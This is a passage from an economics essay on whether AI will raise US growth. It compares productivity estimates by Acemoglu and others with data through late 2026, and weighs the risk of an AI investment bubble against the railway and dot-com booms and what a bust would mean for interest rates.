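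*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, September 2026) makes a similar argument. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about the technology and think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory. Normally each additional machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many workers to use the machines. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears, and even a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth.

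In practice, they argued, five conditions would all have to hold. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever had been automated, which is Summers's point about farming and lighting. Somebody would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain. Finally, AI would have to automate research and so make technology advance explosively. Summers's argument about self-improving AI concerns only this last condition. A shortage of buyers for the extra output would be the problem of secular stagnation.

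Moll and Imas suggested thinking about the economy's future size before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6% a year. They considered growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they said they were not making a forecast. That baseline is more than double the current rate. They have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, which is a much safer claim than the one in their article.

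### The dispute with Acemoglu

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expected much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), he estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Output per hour, the more familiar measure, also rises when workers get more equipment.

Walker put the estimate to Summers as about 0.6% over ten years, which is close. An early draft from April 2024 gave a ceiling of 0.71%, and the later figure is 0.66%. Acemoglu obtained it by multiplying four numbers. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two side by side:

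| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Summers told Walker that he had huge respect for Acemoglu but was not convinced by his analysis, because it left out faster scientific progress and better decision-making. He compared it to an old IBM study that supposedly put the world market for computers at five machines.

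He is right about the formula, which counts only savings on tasks that people already do. But leaving out new discoveries matters less over ten years than over thirty. A drug that AI helps to discover in 2026 needs years of trials before anyone can buy it, and a mathematical proof adds nothing to GDP until somebody finds a use for it. Aghion and Bunel also reach a much larger estimate without any contribution from science. Over ten years, the disagreement about how many tasks AI will take on probably matters more.

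To justify that low number, Acemoglu argued in an article for Fortune (2024) that doctors, for example, would need much more reliable models before AI could help them with diagnosis and prescriptions. He also thought that early experiments exaggerated the gains because they tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, whereas much other work depends on context and has no clear measure of success for a model to learn from. Allowing for this lowers his estimate further, to roughly 0.55%, the figure Lichtenberg (2026) still gave in June 2026 in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

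Acemoglu accepts that the models have improved. He told Fortune (2026) in August that anyone who still dismissed them as "stochastic parrots", machines that string words together without understanding, had their head in the sand, and he praised their mathematical proofs. But his inputs date from 2024, and better models would probably change at least some of them. A newer estimate by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors, also in the MIT comparison, gives gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% by 2030 in its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. The gain in the modest scenario is about what Acemoglu expected, but it arrives in six years instead of ten.

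### The productivity data up to late 2026

US productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth varies widely, however. In May, Musalem's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026) reported growth of 1.6% in the last quarter of 2025 and only 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Jason Furman calculates that growth has also averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019.

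An average of 2.1% is still above the roughly 1.5% that Furman treats as the earlier norm, but AI probably explains little of the increase. Carollo and colleagues found that most of the pickup predates generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a small group of industries accounted for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI grew faster, but this explained little of the overall change. Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, thought firms had been automating in many ways since the pandemic because labour and other costs were rising. In early 2026, his staff estimated a 25% chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth.

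In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were starting to show in the national figures. The weak first quarter that Musalem described makes this conclusion harder to defend, though one quarter isn't enough to refute it.

Furman told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, in July that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. That is far less than AI researchers expect, but already close to Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Furman's includes the effect of giving workers more equipment. Furman expected productivity growth to rise to about 2.5% a year. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that he saw no AI miracle. By his calculation, total factor productivity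 had not driven the growth of 2024 and 2025, and it was falling in 2026.

The J-curve predicts weak productivity figures at this stage, but the figures would also be weak if AI were not very useful to most companies. Evidence from individual firms can help distinguish these explanations. Furman divided companies into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and have little to show for it so far, so their productivity has fallen. Most have barely started. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and are seeing large gains. If that is right, average productivity across the country could rise considerably as other firms catch up, even if the models stopped improving.

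*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, supports part of this picture. Many firms had adopted AI, but few used it deeply. The executives believed that their productivity had risen by more than the researchers could measure. Fortune (2026) reported that Fed researchers attributed such a gap to delays before the extra output appears, and that if the mid-1990s are a guide, a boom may become clear only in retrospect. But executives may also be overrating a tool they have just paid for. That possibility is a problem for Summers's comparison with 1995, which relied on the same kind of testimony.

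Summers's March 2024 forecast has held up so far, although its three-to-five-year period ends between March 2027 and March 2029. The comparison with Greenspan has not yet been borne out. Productivity growth averaged about 3% for nearly a decade after 1995, and a single quarter at 3.6% is far too short a period to match that.

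## AI investment booms and the risk of a bubble

Until the productivity gains arrive, AI supports the American economy mainly through data-centre spending and rising share prices, and both can reverse. When Summers revived the idea of secular stagnation, he began with the housing bubble of the 2000s, an earlier boom that reversed.

In the 2013 IMF speech, Summers said almost everyone agreed there had been too much easy money, borrowing and paper wealth before the financial crisis. Yet the economy had not overheated, as would be expected. Factory capacity was not under strain, unemployment was not remarkably low, and inflation was subdued. If a huge bubble produced only an ordinary economy, he reasoned, demand without the bubble would have been too weak for full employment.

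Mother Jones' *Larry Summers, Secular Stagnation, and the Great Investment Drought* notes that the dot-com bubble of the 1990s did push up employment and wages, even though the housing bubble was bigger. The United States ran a trade deficit of nearly 6% of GDP in 2006, so much of the extra spending went to foreign factories. That partly explains why the housing bubble didn't cause more inflation, but it also fits Summers's theory, because the deficit was the counterpart of surplus saving abroad.

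By the same reasoning, AI spending could be a lasting recovery of investment demand, or it could be a bubble that hides stagnation for a few years, as housing did. Summers does not seem to have asked publicly which it is.

Summers's 2013 speech treated the lack of inflation in the 2000s as a sign of weak demand. By that standard, demand is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2006. *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh, 2026) reports that prices rose by about 3.6% over the year to August, while unemployment was around 4.1%. But inflation had been above the Fed's target for more than five years, since before the AI boom, and the federal deficit exceeds 6% of GDP, as the investor Ruchir Sharma noted in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. High inflation therefore can't show how strong private demand would be without AI.

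### What Summers said about bubbles

In January 2025, Summers said that investors were too complacent and that the enthusiasm at Davos could be like what he had seen there in 2007 (Hetzner, 2025, *Larry Summers warns bubbling asset prices are hitting levels of froth*). He gave meme stocks and crypto tokens as examples.

Summers was more reserved about AI. He was still on OpenAI's board when he spoke with Brunnermeier on 10 September 2025, and he declined to judge anybody's market valuation. He also said that whenever he heard about monopoly in AI, he would read an article about "overbuilding and ruinous competition" within hours, as with the railways. He meant this as a reason to worry less about the AI companies' power, but it is also a reason to worry about their investors, since such competition passes the gains on to customers.

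A month later he told Zeballos-Roig that one could compare the moment to 1997, when the expansion had "substantial room to run". Company earnings were rising quickly while interest rates fell, which he called a rare combination. He was sure that "we have not seen the last technological bubble", a remark that leaves open whether AI is one. He would not say how close the end was, and advised people against trying to time markets. He also gave optimism about AI as one of three reasons the economy had coped with Donald Trump's tariffs better than he expected.

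The comparison with 1997 has held up for a year. According to *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), the stock market rose by 15% between October 2025 and late September 2026, and the shares of AI companies rose by more than 25%. But interest rates are no longer falling, and the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because by October 2002 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was below its level of five years earlier.

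### Railways and fibre-optic cable

People debating whether AI is a bubble often conflate three claims: that the technology is valuable, that investors will earn their money back, and that the spending will support demand for years. Summers's hopes for productivity depend on the technology being valuable, and his argument about the neutral rate depends on the spending lasting. Neither directly requires investors to profit, though investors who lose money eventually stop paying for data centres.

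American railways were valuable, but many of their investors lost their money. Ahamed (2026) writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and that railway spending peaked at nearly 5% of GDP. Many lines duplicated each other or crossed thinly populated states. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for a line to the Pacific coast. He raised $14 million, then began lending the railway his depositors' money. His bank failed in September 1873. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had halted.

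The railway network still grew to 164,000 miles by 1890 and 254,000 by 1916. American GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026) in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Railways were an important cause of that growth, though not the only one. Spending on railways also recovered after about five years, then went through two more busts.

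Ahamed writes that investment in information technology rose from 3% of GDP to nearly 5% in the second half of the 1990s. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed at the time. The cable became the backbone of the modern internet, and productivity growth stayed high for several years after the crash. But the companies that spent the most captured little of the gain, as the economist Paul Krugman recalled in a conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman (Krugman 2026, *bubbel trubbel*).

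AI hardware wears out much faster than track or cable. When a railway went bankrupt, its new owners could run trains on the line for decades. Chips bought in 2026 will be largely obsolete by 2030, so a bust would leave less behind, apart from the buildings and power supply.

### The gains that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter started from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which they expected to total $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. They assumed that companies keep investing until the last dollar earns only the required real return of 15% a year. In their model, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector, so they inferred from the growth of the capital stock how much more productive managers think AI has become.

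The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If this just replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they owned about $620 billion of it. The spending from 2024 to 2027 is enough to raise that stock to about $1,670 billion and keep it there:

- replacing worn-out capital in the first year: $155 billion
- adding new capital: about $1,050 billion
- replacing worn-out capital over the next three years: about $1,250 billion

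The stock grows by a factor of 2.7, so managers must believe productivity in the AI sector has risen by the same factor. If they are right, AI adds about 5% to American GDP by 2030, several times what Acemoglu expects over a decade.

Wachter and Wachter calculate what companies would have to expect for their spending to make sense, and they accept that the expectation may be wrong. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, or companies may each be building for a share of the market that they can't all win. When the calculation is done for each company separately, Amazon's spending makes sense only if productivity doubles, and Oracle's only if it rises sixfold. Wachter and Wachter write that if the gains don't appear, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

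The spending could fall sharply even if the managers are right. Once the capital stock reaches its new size, companies only need to replace what wears out. In the paper's moderate scenario, where no further breakthrough follows, that costs $441 billion a year, 60% less than the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. The technology would be valuable and investors would break even, yet investment demand would drop by about 2% of GDP. The faster growth that remained would raise the safe real interest rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

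Another breakthrough of the same size would keep spending at around $1,190 billion a year. Wachter and Wachter put the chance of at least one such breakthrough by 2030 at 75%, but this figure follows entirely from their assumption of a 50% chance in each of two years. Summers's argument about interest rates may require AI to keep improving in large jumps, which is a much stronger condition than being useful.

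Bernstein, who chaired Joe Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, doubts that the existing investment will pay off. He and Ryan Cummings argued that the gap between the industry's spending and investors' returns had widened since 2025, and that the revenue needed to close it looked implausibly large. In the conversation with Krugman in November 2026, Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" but expected it to raise productivity significantly.

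Furman said he took different sides on different days about whether AI was a bubble. He worried that customers can switch easily between AI companies, and that as models improve, the older ones become good enough for most purposes. This is close to the ruinous competition Summers had read about. But Furman had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and its shares had since risen about 2,000%. He also thought even a fairly small chance of Anthropic taking over everything could justify its valuation.

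That last argument is a better justification for the share prices than for the spending. If a company's value depends on a 5% chance of enormous success, its share price may be reasonable, but there is still a 95% chance of disappointment, probably followed by cuts in investment.

Krugman was "surprisingly uncertain" about whether AI investment was a bubble. He did not see the kind of popular enthusiasm that existed in the late 1990s, when bars showed business news instead of sport, and he noted that established companies were doing most of the spending. But those companies' cash flow no longer covered the spending.

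### From profits to debt

When Bernstein first warned of a bubble in October 2025, he was less worried about debt, because the large technology companies were paying for much of the boom out of their profits. A year later, the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow: their operations brought in less cash than they spent on investment, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Gomes (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, about half of which would need outside finance, in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*.

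Some commitments don't show up as ordinary debt. Wachter and Wachter found that leases Microsoft had signed but that had not yet begun grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Sharma expected off-balance-sheet leases and other hidden debts at the largest cloud companies to grow by about $3 trillion over ten years. He also described circular financing, in which a technology company invests in an AI company that then buys its services, so some of the investor's money returns as revenue.

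If a company builds a useless data centre with its profits, its shareholders lose money. If it borrowed the money, its lenders may lose too, and may then lend less to businesses outside AI. Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the railway boom, which helps explain why the failure of one bank did so much damage. Gomes argued that the Fed needs much better information about who would bear the losses this time.

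### What a bust would do

A bust would cut both AI investment and the extra spending by shareholders, which Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, describes as the two ways AI supports demand.

Suppose that AI investment falls by 2% of GDP, roughly back to its 2023 share, and that households lose $10 trillion on the stock market. If households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, that removes about another 1% of GDP, for a total of 3%. The real neutral rate would then fall by 1.2 to 1.5 points, using the earlier estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 points for each 1% of GDP in lost spending. The nominal neutral rate, which Summers puts at 4 to 4.5%, would drop to between 2.5% and 3.3%. The effect on the United States would be smaller to the extent that the cuts fell on foreign chipmakers, and larger if lenders got into trouble.

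The lower end of this range is the 2.5% that Summers uses for the years before the pandemic, when he still worried about stagnation. The Fed could reach such a rate, so the country would probably avoid secular stagnation in the strict sense even without AI spending on this scale. The more immediate danger is a recession that the Fed has too little room to fight. After the dot-com crash it cut its rate from 6.5% to 1%, and even then the recovery relied on a housing bubble. In October 2026 Warsh announced that the rate would stay at 3.75 to 4%, which leaves less than 4 percentage points to cut before it reaches zero. High inflation might also delay the first cuts, although it would make a nominal rate of zero more stimulating by lowering the real rate.

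Krugman (2026) argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* that lower rates would do little to revive spending on short-lived equipment such as chips, just as high rates have done little to slow it. The recovery would have to come from housing, offices and factories, which he thinks the boom is crowding out. During the 1990s boom, money from abroad allowed other investment to rise alongside technology investment. In the current boom, other investment has fallen as a share of GDP, so lower rates might prompt more postponed building than they did in 2001.

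Krugman nevertheless warned that a collapse in AI investment could leave the economy in a liquidity trap, with interest rates stuck at the lower bound. EconoTimes' *Krugman Outlines AI, Inflation and Debt Risks to U.S. Economy* (2026) reported that he presented this as a scenario, not a forecast. In Domani's *Sul rialzo dei tassi l’Ia non ci salverà*, Francesco Saraceno, an economist at Sciences Po, linked the risk directly to Summers's theory, warning that the economy could fall back into secular stagnation if AI turned out to be a bubble.

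Interest rates could also end up low after a boom that succeeds. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), rates rise while companies are building AI capital. But AI also shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save more of it, so rates settle below where they started once the capital is in place. Overoptimistic investors get the economy to this point, because companies would build too little at realistic share prices. If the optimism fades too early, the economy returns to where it began. If the optimism lasts long enough, share prices still fall, but the capital remains and wages are higher, even though workers receive a smaller share of total income.

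Caballero's model is theoretical, and he chose its numbers for illustration. If he is right, however, a high neutral rate during the boom is a poor guide to the rate after it.
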